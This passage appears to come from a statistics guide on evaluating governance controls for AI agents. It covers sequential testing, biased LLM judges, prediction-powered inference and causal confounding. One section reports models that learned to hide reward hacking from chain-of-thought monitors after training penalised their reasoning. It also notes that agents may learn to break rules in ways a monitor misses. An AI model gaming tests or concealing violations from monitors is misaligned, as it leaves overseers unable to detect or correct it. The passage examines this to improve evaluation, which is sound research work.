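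One solution is to plan a few looks at the data and use a stricter p-value cut-off at each. With five equally spaced looks, a cut-off of about 0.016 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Anytime-valid methods let the team look as often as it likes. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains one kind, the e-process, as a series of bets against the null hypothesis.

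In the invented example, we could start with $1 and, on every task where the conditions disagree, bet half our money that the governed run was the safe one. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the control does nothing, wins and losses are equally likely, so on average the money doesn't grow. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long we keep betting (Ville's inequality). We can therefore check after every task and reject the null hypothesis as soon as we have $20.

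With 15 wins and 3 losses, in any order, the dollar becomes:

1.5¹⁵ × 0.5³ = $55

This corresponds to a p-value of 1/55, or 0.018, which is weaker evidence than the 0.0075 from McNemar's test on the same data. The equivalent for intervals is a confidence sequence, which *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) defines as a series of intervals over the course of a study, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value.

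A test that lets a team check results repeatedly and stop early needs a larger maximum sample. Schultzberg (2026), of Spotify, calculates in *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping* that a test based on confidence sequences needs a maximum of two to three times the ordinary sample size to keep the same power. A team that would have needed 189 pairs should plan for roughly 380 to 570, though it may stop much sooner. The approximation becomes unreliable when the outcome occurs in 1% of cases or fewer, as serious violations often do. How much early stopping shortens a test also depends on the size of the effect. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, notes that comparing two closely matched models may take almost the whole benchmark.

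### Does the control work better on one model than another?

Suppose the team repeats its study on a second model, B. The control lowers violations by 6 points on model A, with a standard error of 2.08, and by 4 points on model B, with a standard error of 2.2. The first result is significant and the second is not (p = 0.07), but this does not show that the control works on A but not on B. The difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may itself be far from significant, as the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned in 2006.

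The right test compares the two effects directly:

difference between effects = 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points

standard error = √(2.08² + 2.2²) = 3.03 percentage points

95% confidence interval = 2 ± 5.9 = −3.9 to 7.9 percentage points

The p-value is 0.51, so there is hardly any evidence that the control works better on A. If both models attempted the same tasks, the team should instead subtract the control's effect on B from its effect on A for each task, then average the differences and find the standard error of that average.

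In the banking study, software controls lowered the share of vacuous deferrals by the same 36.5 percentage points when the researchers nudged the risk scores upwards and when they removed information. The p-values were 0.062 and 0.004 respectively, because the second estimate was more precise. The study also did not directly test the growth in the informativeness advantage from 0.47 to 0.57. Treating the two published intervals as independent gives an increase of 0.10, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.22.

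The difference between a control's effects on two models is hard to detect because both estimates contribute error. Detecting a difference as large as the effect itself takes twice as many tasks per model as detecting the effect on one model, and detecting a difference half that size takes eight times as many. Most studies of several models are too small to show which model a control works best on.

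### Preregistration

In a preregistration, researchers write down their hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and tests before they collect data, ideally in a public registry. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, published a detailed plan while their experiments were still running. In their simulated economy, 200 AI agents share a pool of resources and work on joint projects. The agents live under one of four arrangements:

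- no rules
- norms that they agree among themselves
- rules that they write and software enforces
- enforced rules with financial incentives and a simulated human adjudicator

The plan is valuable mainly for its falsification thresholds. Ruan and Zhang predict that agents under the full system will complete more than 80% of project milestones, and will count the prediction as false if the agents complete fewer than 50%. They predict less than 40% for agents without rules, and say that more than 60% would mean governance isn't needed. They set a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0083 for the six main comparisons and rule out changing the number of comparisons afterwards. They call findings from secondary analyses "hypothesis-generating, not confirmatory".

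A published plan also lets outsiders find its weaknesses before anyone knows the results. The six corrected comparisons cover cooperation and deception, but the plan defines a successful experiment by other outcomes, including milestones. The authors had not yet chosen the main language model. With ten runs per arrangement, they expect 80% power only for very large effects, of at least 1.5 standard deviations.

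One test in the plan is weaker than stated. It will check whether the system detects a coordinated voting bloc in more than half of runs. Nine detections in ten runs would give a p-value of 0.011, which is above the cut-off, so only ten out of ten would be significant. If the true detection rate were 90%, the test would reach significance 35% of the time, not the 80% stated.

Preregistration is easier to undermine in AI research than in medicine, because a team can run the whole experiment privately in an afternoon and register its predictions the next day, already knowing the results. Public registration shows when a team wrote its plan but not what the team had already seen. Testing on fresh tasks written by someone else protects against this better. Researchers should also say what kind of plan they had. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026)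 does this well. Its human study was registered publicly, and the paper makes clear that the plan for its AI simulations was only an internal code freeze.

Preregistration leaves researchers free to explore, despite a common objection that it doesn't, as long as the paper labels the results as exploratory. Nobody can predict everything a new kind of agent will do, and a researcher who notices something strange in the logs should follow it up. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) keeps its registered main tests separate from 42 exploratory ones, which it corrects as a single group.

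Researchers can also explore first and then confirm. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) ran its experiments in stages, using earlier results to design later stages but fixing each stage's protocol before collecting its data. Running a new stage costs far less with AI agents than with patients. A team that finds its control works only on payment tasks can write 200 new payment tasks and test that one claim, without correcting for the search that led to it.

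## Scoring errors that differ between the two conditions

The tests and intervals so far assume that the scores are correct. But an LLM judge, a keyword filter or a human reviewer will miss some violations and flag some harmless runs. The effect on a comparison depends mainly on whether these mistakes are equally common in both conditions.

### Equal and unequal errors

Two numbers describe a scorer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of compliant runs that it passes. The runs it flags are a mixture of violations it caught and compliant runs it flagged by mistake:

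observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If both numbers are the same in the two conditions, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets can't exceed 1, so errors that are equal in both conditions usually shrink a difference. They reverse it only if the scorer is worse than guessing. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the factor is 0.75, and a real fall from 12% to 6% is measured as a fall from 14% to 9.5%. A team would then need about 800 separate tasks per condition for 80% power, instead of 354.

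Unequal errors are more dangerous, because they can create a difference or reverse one:

| Scorer's errors | Sensitivity, ungoverned / governed | Specificity, ungoverned / governed | True rates | Observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% / 80% | 95% / 95% | 12% → 6% | 14.0% → 9.5% |
| More missed violations with the control | 90% / 45% | 99% / 99% | 12% → 12% | 11.7% → 6.3% |
| More false alarms with the control | 90% / 90% | 99% / 92% | 12% → 6% | 11.7% → 12.9% |

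In the middle row, the control has no effect, but violations seem to have almost halved because the judge misses more of them in the governed outputs. In the bottom row, the control halved violations but appears to have made the agent slightly worse. A 7-point drop in specificity is enough to cause this because compliant runs far outnumber violations, so a small rise in the false alarm rate adds many false alarms.

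A team could calculate the true violation rates if it knew the scorer's sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition. But estimating sensitivity well takes many confirmed violations.

Real scorers can be much less sensitive than the ones in the table. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested agents on 120 office cases in which the agent can't see the facts that make an action forbidden. For example, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but one of the files is meant only for HR and managers. The paper also tested a simple filter that looks for dollar amounts, certain percentages and words such as "salary". The filter flagged 122 of 304 real violations and 5 of 296 compliant runs, for a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%. If a team used this filter as its scorer, and the filter's error rates were the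 same in both conditions, the team would measure only 38% of any true difference.

### How a control changes what the scorer sees

Errors are unlikely to be equal if the control changes the agent's output as well as its behaviour. Suppose a governed agent sends a confidential file in its third step and announces in its last that it can't share confidential material. A judge that relies on the final message will score this run as safe. (Leaving refusals out altogether changes the denominator, which causes a different bias.)

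Many controls also make answers shorter. Shorter answers give a judge less text in which to notice a violation, but their quality scores may suffer too, since LLM judges tend to give higher scores to long and confident responses. Policy language can also raise or lower scores. A judge may count "in line with our data policy" as evidence of compliance, while a keyword filter may flag the same sentence if it also contains the word "confidential".

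Gates often leave a notice in the log, such as "action blocked by policy". One judge might count the blocked attempt as a violation, and another might treat the notice as proof that the run was safe. Any scorer can also tell from the notice which condition the run came from.

A scorer can apply the same standard to every run and still err at different rates in the two conditions, because some violations are easier to spot than others. Suppose a judge catches all blatant violations and a quarter of subtle ones. The ungoverned agent commits 16 blatant and 8 subtle violations, and the control eliminates 12 of the blatant ones. The control halves violations, from 24 to 12, but the judge's count falls by two-thirds, from 18 to 6.

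This problem is worst when the control is itself an LLM monitor and the team uses the same model as the judge. If the monitor detects and blocks 15 of 24 violations, the 9 that remain are those the model doesn't detect. The judge will probably miss them too, so the measured count would fall from 15 to zero when the true count fell from 24 to 9.

Researchers can also build unequal scoring into a study's design. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González automatically gave perfect scores to templated deferrals, which only the governed condition produced.

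### High agreement with humans is not enough

Researchers who use an LLM judge often have people score some of the same outputs and report how well the two agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

By convention, researchers call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" agreement and one above 0.8 "almost perfect". Kappa measures how often the judge disagrees with people, but it gives little information about which condition the disagreements favour.

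In the opening example of a useless control, the agent commits 24 violations in each condition, but the judge misses half of the governed ones. The judge still agrees with people on 388 of the 400 runs, or 97%. Chance would give about 81% agreement, so kappa is 0.84, which is labeled "almost perfect". Yet the judge's errors make violations appear to halve under the control, with a p-value of 0.036 on the unpaired z-test.

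Arawjo measured how often biased judges lead to false positives by simulating comparisons with no true difference and running ordinary tests on the judges' raw scores. With yes-or-no scores, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but in one setting, tests on scores from a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was greatest at agreement of about 0.8 to 0.9 and returned to normal only above 0.99.

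Better agreement can mean more false findings, probably because a consistent judge makes fewer random errors that would hide its bias, so the same bias is more likely to produce a statistically significant difference. The false positive rate stayed at about 5% with simulated judges that had no bias, which suggests that bias was the main problem.

The same thing happened with real data. Arawjo had six LLMs score 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The average of the six LLMs' scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human scores on a random sample, but a test on the raw averages showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The LLMs had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. These errors are tiny on a scale from 1 to 5, but with hundreds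 of essays they were enough to produce a highly significant result. A governance control can change an agent's output at least as much as a new topic changes an essay.

Bias can also hide an improvement. In an example from Arawjo with synthetic data, the student with the job-interview app adds two dozen style rules to the model's instructions to make its feedback to users plainer. An LLM judge then gives 60 pieces of feedback from each condition a score out of 25. It rates the new version 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules seem to have no effect.

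But this judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and the rules make the feedback shorter. The student scores 15 outputs from each condition by hand and uses those scores to correct the comparison. After this correction, the new version is 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Arawjo built the example with a true gain of 1.5 points and a length bias that almost exactly cancels it. Agreement between the judge and the student was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the agreement check alone would have given the student no reason to doubt the first result.

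### Prediction-powered inference

The method behind this correction is called prediction-powered inference. It combines many cheap scores from a judge with a few trusted ones from people. For an average or a rate, the basic version works like this:

1. The judge scores every run in both conditions.
2. The team draws a random sample of runs from each condition, and people score them.
3. Within each sample, the team subtracts the average judge score from the average human score. This estimates the judge's error in that condition.
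4. The team adds the result to the judge's average over all runs, which removes the estimated error.
5. The confidence interval allows for the uncertainty in both the judge's average and the correction.

Suppose a team does 2,000 runs in each condition and has people score a random 200 of them. In the ungoverned sample, the judge misses two violations and raises two false alarms, so the errors cancel out in its violation count. In the governed sample, it misses 12 violations and raises no false alarms.

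| | Ungoverned | Governed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's violation rate, all 2,000 runs | 12% | 6% |
| Judge's violation rate, 200-run sample | 12% | 6% |
| Human violation rate, same 200 runs | 12% | 12% |
| Correction | 0 points | +6 points |
| **Corrected violation rate** | 12% | 12% |

The 6-point reduction disappears. The uncertainty of each corrected rate comes from two sources:

variance of the corrected rate ≈ (variance of judge scores ÷ all runs) + (variance of human score minus judge score ÷ human-scored runs)

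In the example, treating the two conditions as independent, this gives very different intervals depending on what the team does:

| Analysis | Reduction | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores alone | 6 points | 4.2 to 7.8 |
| Judge's error subtracted as if known exactly | 0 points | −1.8 to 1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 points | −4.2 to 4.2 |
| Human scores alone | 0 points | −6.4 to 6.4 |

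The second row subtracts the estimated bias but ignores the uncertainty in that estimate, which comes from only 200 runs per condition. The resulting interval is less than half as wide as it should be. The bottom row shows that the judge is still useful despite its bias, because it makes the interval about a third narrower than it would be with human scores alone.

A judge can also be so poor that using it adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. With enough human labels, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on those labels alone.

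### How much the judge adds

Before paying for human labels, a team can estimate how much the judge will help. If people score n runs per condition out of a total of N, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and theirs, the combined data are worth roughly this many human scores:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

The effective sample size ranges from n when the judge is useless (ρ² = 0) to N when it is perfect (ρ² = 1). In the example, ρ² is about 0.47 in the governed condition, so the 200 human scores have an effective sample size of about 350. In the ungoverned condition, ρ² is about 0.82 and the effective sample size is about 760.

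The gain is often modest. With 30 human scores, 300 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective sample size is 47. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. For a small study, having people score everything may be simpler.

The method depends on several conditions:

- The team must choose the runs for human scoring at random. If it picks runs that look interesting, the judge's errors on those runs may not be typical.
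- In a paired design, people must score the same tasks in both conditions.
- The team can't tune the judge on the same human scores.
- The human scores must be good, since the method treats them as correct. If people make the same mistake as the judge, the correction will miss it.

Arawjo advises at least 30 human scores per condition and refuses to report results with fewer than 15. For rare violations, even 30 seems too few. The judge in the example is wrong on 6% of governed runs, so a sample of 30 has a 16% chance of containing no errors. The correction would then be zero, as if the judge were perfect. By the exact version of the rule of three, 30 agreements in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

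Arawjo suggests guarding against this by adding two imaginary runs per condition, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the interval now includes the uncertainty in that estimate. A better solution, if feasible, is to have people score a few hundred runs.

Arawjo tested the correction on the essay data by drawing a new random sample of 30 essays per topic 300 times. The corrected method would have produced a false finding in 3.7% of these draws, the same rate as using the human scores alone. The uncorrected analysis gives the same false result every time because it never uses the human scores.

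### Blind scorers and frozen outputs

The correction can't remove bias from the human scores. If the people who built a control also score its outputs, they may score governed runs too leniently without meaning to. A team can reduce this risk by hiding the condition from the scorers, shuffling the runs and removing signs such as block notices. The team should keep a record of whether each action took effect, because removing a notice could otherwise make a blocked email look like a sent one. It can also ask the scorers to guess each run's condition. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

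It also helps to freeze the outputs before anyone scores them, so that the team can't adjust a prompt or repeat a run that went badly after seeing the scores. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tests VeriWeave, a rule-based gate that allows an agent's action, denies it or sends it to a human for review. It compares the gate with other systems on 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules. The researchers froze every system's decisions before giving the scenarios to two annotators, who worked separately and saw neither the decisions nor the researchers' own provisional labels.

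The annotators agreed with each other on all 150 cases, but the researchers' provisional labels matched theirs on only 120. In the other 30, the researchers had marked the case for review, while the annotators would have allowed the action. VeriWeave was right on 80% of cases, and all 30 of its mistakes were also unnecessary reviews. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose language model, was right on 97.3%.

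The provisional labels would probably have reversed this ranking. If VeriWeave's 30 errors are the same cases as the 30 wrong labels, as the matching counts suggest, it would have scored 100% against the provisional labels. Gemma would have scored about 78%. This could happen without any cheating, because people who write a cautious policy tend to write cautious labels.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also report 98.9% accuracy on 60,000 synthetic cases, but the answer key for those cases follows the same principles as the gate. The blind test is much more informative, but complete agreement on 150 policy decisions is unusual and may mean that the cases were fairly clear-cut. The two annotators may also have shared a bias, such as being more lenient than a company's lawyers would be.

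### Human review of what the agent did

Some studies label each test case in advance as risky or safe, but an agent won't always behave as the label implies. Wu and Gong ran five models on 60 risky and 60 safe cases, without any policy in the models' instructions. People then reviewed all 600 runs and changed 32 labels (5.3%). The agent had avoided the violation in 14 runs of risky cases and committed one in 18 runs of safe cases.

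The 5.3% error rate did not hold across both conditions. When Wu and Gong added general policy rules to the instructions, violations on risky cases fell from 286 of 300 (95.3%) to 122 of 300 (40.7%). With the rules in place, the agents also committed 17 violations on safe cases. The advance labels would therefore have been wrong on 195 of the 600 governed runs (32.5%). Anyone who relied on them would have counted 300 violations in each condition and concluded that the rules had no effect.

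Wu and Gong describe the review of the governed runs inconsistently. They state more than once that people reviewed all 600 runs, but also that this analysis is based on the original experimental logs. The reduction is too large for a few wrong labels to explain, but readers need to know whether both conditions received the same review.

Partial reviews can also cause bias. A team surprised by 12 violations in the governed condition may recheck each one and decide that 3 weren't violations. If it doesn't recheck the 24 ungoverned violations as strictly, the control will look better than it is. Reviewing only flagged runs, even in both conditions, removes false alarms but never finds the violations the scorer missed. A fair review covers either every run or a random sample from each condition, including runs the scorer passed.

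### Controls that change the measure and leave the behaviour alone

A control can also lower a metric by teaching the system to hide what the metric detects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Developers can often spot this by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In one small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too.

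Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned would have had a sensitivity of 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, the monitor would have counted 89 of every 100 hacks at the start and 80 of the corresponding 126 at the end, a fall of about 10%. A simple count of hacking terms would have shown a larger fall, of 61%.

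The report also compares this run with a similar one in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first. Two small runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in other models, though. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

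Anthropic has had accidents similar to Google's. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) argues that these incidents give a misleading picture of how well aligned its models are. ("CoT" means chain of thought.) Developers might not notice a model gaming its tests, or might see bad behaviour and wrongly think it was unintentional. The post adds that the damage to the conclusions of Anthropic's risk report is limited because the report doesn't rely much on reading the models' reasoning.

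The same problem can arise with a governance control that punishes agents whenever a monitor detects a violation. The agents may learn to follow the rule or to break it in ways the monitor misses. If the study uses the monitor's count as its safety metric, both outcomes will look like success. To tell them apart, the team needs a measure that the control doesn't use, such as a check of which files left the company.

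## Whether the governance control caused the difference

A team can be wrong about why violations fell even if it counted them correctly, scored both conditions fairly and ruled out chance. The governed runs may have had easier tasks, used a newer model or taken place in a quieter week.

### What a causal effect is

The causal effect of a control on a task is the difference between what the agent would do without the control and with it, everything else being the same. Because agents behave partly at random, this effect is the probability of a violation on that task without the control minus the probability with it. Most studies try to estimate the average effect over many tasks.

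A single run reveals the outcome in only one condition. If researchers govern some tasks and leave others ungoverned, the comparison mixes two things:

observed difference = average effect of the control on the governed tasks + difference the two groups would have shown without any control

The last term is the bias from confounding. Suppose an agent breaks the rules on 12% of finance tasks and 6% of scheduling tasks, and a company governs only the scheduling tasks, using a control that has no effect. The observed difference of 6 percentage points comes entirely from the last term. With 200 tasks of each kind, the unpaired z-test gives a p-value of 0.036, and more tasks would make it smaller. The p-value is correct evidence that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the control or the type of task caused the difference.

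Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin flip decides which tasks get the control, the last term averages to zero, even for differences between tasks that nobody has noticed or measured. The groups in any one study will still differ somewhat by chance, but standard errors and p-values already allow for that.

Unlike doctors, AI researchers can also run the same case twice. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that discourages medical chatbots from giving firm answers when they lack information. In an interim version of the study, the models answered mostly different questions under the two conditions. Afrasyab replaced it with a set of 300 questions that each model answered under both prompts, so differences between the questions could no longer explain the difference in results.

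Even when the tasks are identical, the governed and ungoverned runs may differ in more than the control, because the model may change between them. Researchers should mix the two kinds of run in random order and restore the files and accounts to the same starting state before each run.

The outcome also has to be possible in both conditions. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models identical requests to transfer money, with and without the software to do it. With the software, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the transfer rules in up to 85% of cases in one category. Without it, the model couldn't transfer anything, so its rate had to be zero. The study does show that a model's refusal in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do with tools.

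The same study compares a condition in which software blocked forbidden transfers with one in which it let them through. On one set of requests, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases with blocking and completed them in 41% without it. The paper attributes the gap to blocking, but the software blocked nothing in the second condition, so something else must explain the lower rate there.

### The Governor study

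In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) tested a control called Governor on DunCrew, a system that runs an LLM agent on a user's own computer. Software labels each of the agent's steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. When the sequence of labels matches one of seven rules, Governor adds a warning to the model's next prompt but doesn't force the model to follow it. For example, after 12 exploration steps in a row, Governor adds a warning to stop and try a completely different approach.

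The outcome was task success, which raises the same causal questions as a violation rate. Deng switched Governor on partway through eight days of ordinary use:

| Period in 2026 | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 27–30, without Governor | 101 | 89 | 88.1% |
| March 31–April 3, with Governor | 246 | 232 | 94.3% |

The success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points, but chance is a plausible explanation. The pooled z-test gives a p-value of 0.047, the Yates-corrected chi-square test gives 0.078, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 13.1 points. Governor uses the Yates-corrected test with a threshold of 0.05 to decide whether to tighten or loosen its rules, and the study's main result would not meet that threshold. If one of the 12 early failures had been a success, the z-test's p-value would have been 0.09.

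The design is a bigger problem than chance. Deng froze the system prompt, tool definitions and skill templates for all eight days, but acknowledges that the tasks, the user's habits and other parts of the software may have changed over that time. The rise in runs from about 25 a day to about 62 is some reason to suspect that the work did change. If the user had moved from a few long projects to many short errands, success would probably have risen even without Governor. Runs also became shorter (from an average of 22.2 steps to 14.0) and used 44% fewer tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Both changes could be due to Governor or to easier tasks.

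Deng also revised the governor's thresholds over four versions and disabled one rule, so the later runs may not all have had the same control.

The paper's other main comparison is much weaker evidence, despite having a smaller p-value than the before-and-after comparison. After deployment, runs in which at least one rule fired succeeded 96.4% of the time (186 of 193), while runs in which no rule fired succeeded 86.8% of the time (46 of 53). The pooled z-test gives a p-value of 0.008. But a rule can fire only if a run lasts long enough to match it. Runs in which no rule fired lasted 5.6 steps on average, and Deng notes that their failures mostly came in the first few steps, before any rule could apply. An early failure therefore always counts against the group in which no rule fired.

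Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* gives the classic example of cancer patients who must survive long enough after diagnosis to start a treatment. Patients who die before then count as untreated, so the treated group seems to live longer even if the treatment does nothing. According to *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, the bias can arise whenever researchers use information from after the start of follow-up to decide who counts as treated.

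A useless control can produce the same pattern. Suppose a control adds a blank line to the prompt after 12 steps. Of 100 runs, 25 end before the blank line is added, and 20 of those succeed. The other 75 get the blank line, and 70 of them succeed. The success rate is 93% with the blank line and 80% without it.

The bias can also go the other way. Deng applied the same labels to 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs. Failed runs averaged 30.1 steps, compared with 16.0 for successful runs. If Governor had been running there, the runs with warnings would probably have had the lower success rate.

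Deng's assessment of individual rules has the same flaw. The paper calls the rule against too much exploration the most valuable because 98.6% of the 146 runs in which it fired succeeded. The count of 146 runs is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because only 143 of the 347 runs contained three exploration steps in a row, and this rule required at least eight in its first version and 12 in its latest.

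### A trial that would settle it

Software could randomly switch Governor on or off at the start of each task, with equal probability. Both conditions would then cover the same days, users and software updates. This trial would assign tasks at random, whereas the trials in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* randomly assign people to use AI or not. The main analysis would compare all runs with Governor on to all runs with it off, whether or not a rule fired. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* explains that a trial counts every outcome after assignment towards the assigned group, so early failures can't all end up in one group.

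If Governor really raises success from 88.1% to 94.3%, the trial would need about 325 runs per condition for 80% power. At the study's average pace of 43 runs a day, that would take 15 days. If the true gain is 3 points, the trial would need about 1,620 runs per condition and take two and a half months.

The team could learn more by running Governor silently in the "off" condition and recording when it would have sent a warning. They could then fairly compare the runs in which a rule fired with those in which it would have fired, because the two conditions are identical until the first warning.

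Randomising within a run gives even more detail. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, studied customer-service agents that propose actions such as cancelling an order. For each proposal, software chose at random whether the action went ahead or a second model reviewed it first, so a single run contained several small experiments.

The effect of one review depends on whether others follow it. Sawarni and colleagues estimate the effect when later reviews are still assigned at random, which requires no assumption beyond the randomised design. They also estimate the effect when no later reviews follow, and how much a team would gain by always reviewing one kind of action. The last two estimates depend on a statistical model of how the effect varies with the run's history. To check the model, they ran nine review policies directly, 456 times each, and the direct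 estimate fell inside the model's interval for eight of the nine.

Breaking results down by type of request can help in deciding where to use a control. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, reviewing requests to read information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for account details raised task success. The paper makes many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and recommends confirming promising results in separate trials.

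Sawarni and colleagues list four assumptions behind their method, which also help to explain Governor's difficulties:

- The outcome they observe in a run is the one that its assigned conditions produce. This fails if the control changes during the study.
- Given the run's history, assignment is unrelated to how the run would have turned out. A coin flip guarantees this.
- Every option they want to compare has some chance of being chosen. Governor's rules always fire when their conditions hold, so after deployment there are no runs in exactly the same state without a warning.
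- One run doesn't affect another. DunCrew has a persistent memory, so an agent could save a lesson from a governed run and use it in an ungoverned one. A trial should give the two conditions separate memories.

### Controls that combine several changes

A randomised trial can show that a governance layer reduced violations without showing which part of it did. Such a layer often adds text to the prompt, lets the agent try again after a refusal, uses more computing time and gives the agent signs that someone is monitoring or testing it. Any of these could change the agent's behaviour.

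*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails in which a model forecasts the consequences of each action and software blocks the action if the forecast looks dangerous. On office tasks, agents with these guardrails used 6.3 times as many tokens as agents without them. Safety scores rose for all four models, but the gains could persist even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the forecasts. At least some of the benefit may therefore have come from making the agent stop and reconsider.

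Corrupted forecasts act as a placebo: they keep the form of the control and remove the part that is supposed to work. Afrasyab used a similar idea with the medical prompt, which makes the model answer under four headings. The two extra conditions kept the headings and changed the instructions:

| Prompt | Unsafe overconfident answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% |
| Headings, with no instruction to hold back or commit | 37.7% |
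| Headings, with an instruction to hold back when information is insufficient | 22.9% |
| Headings, with an instruction to commit to an answer | 79.8% |

The full prompt reduced unsafe answers by 23.8 percentage points. Afrasyab attributes 9.0 points, or 38%, to the prompt's structure and 14.8 to the instruction to hold back. However, the placebo prompt still asked the model to state whether the information was sufficient, which is arguably part of the treatment, so the headings alone may account for less than 38%.

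A placebo prompt should also be about as long as the real one. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder not to see patterns that aren't there with a reminder of similar length that asked only for a clear, properly formatted answer. For Governor, a placebo could be an equally long message, sent at the same moments, that reports only the number of steps so far. If a gate lets an agent retry, the ungoverned agent should get the same number of attempts and the same computing budget.

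An ablation removes one part of a control to see how the result changes. It may be inconclusive if each part has a small effect. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), the share of safe runs rose from 89.4% to 92.9% across a series of increasingly strict guardrails. But the difference between checking an agent's text and checking its actions was not significant (p = 0.744), and neither was the further gain from correcting its plans (p = 0.614). A company therefore can't use this experiment to decide which of these layers it could omit.

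The order in which researchers add or remove parts can also change the result. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, which checks each proposed action against the agent's access permissions, a "constitution" written by its owner, and a contract describing what the action does on the site where it will take place. AgentBound then applies the strictest verdict. The researchers plan to test four configurations: permissions alone, permissions with the constitution, permissions with the site contracts, and all three.

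This is a factorial design, in which researchers test every combination of two or more parts. The paper has no results yet, but invented numbers show why all four configurations are useful. Suppose permissions alone let 100 forbidden actions through:

| Forbidden actions that get through | Without site contracts | With site contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **Without constitution** | 100 | 50 |
| **With constitution** | 40 | 30 |

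The constitution stops 60 actions if it is added first but only 20 if the contracts are already in place, because the two controls stop some of the same actions. A team that added the constitution first would credit the contracts with stopping only 10 actions, even though they could stop 50 without the constitution. The difference between 60 and 20 is called an interaction, and estimating it requires data from all four cells.

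All four configurations in the planned test include permissions, so the test can't measure what permissions contribute. The benchmark also supplies the proposed action in advance, so it can check whether AgentBound gives the right verdict, but not how an agent would respond to being refused.

The same question applies to the sanction scheme in *Institutional AI*, which combined fines with a notice each round about what the system was monitoring and each firm's status. A condition with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

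### When a company cannot randomise

A company that must install a control everywhere at once, for legal or practical reasons, can still do better than a simple before-and-after comparison.

An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after the change. The team fits a model such as:

violation rate in week t = starting level + trend × t + jump when the control starts + change in trend × weeks since then

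Suppose the violation rate averages 12% in the eight weeks before the control and 6% in the eight weeks after. If the rate was already falling by half a percentage point a week, that trend alone would lower the second average to 8%. We could then attribute only 2 points of the 6-point fall to the control.

This design assumes that the old trend would have continued, that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, and that the team kept recording violations in the same way. Companies also often install a control after an unusually bad spell, when results tend to improve even without the control (regression to the mean). The Governor study had only four days of data before deployment, which is too little to estimate a trend.

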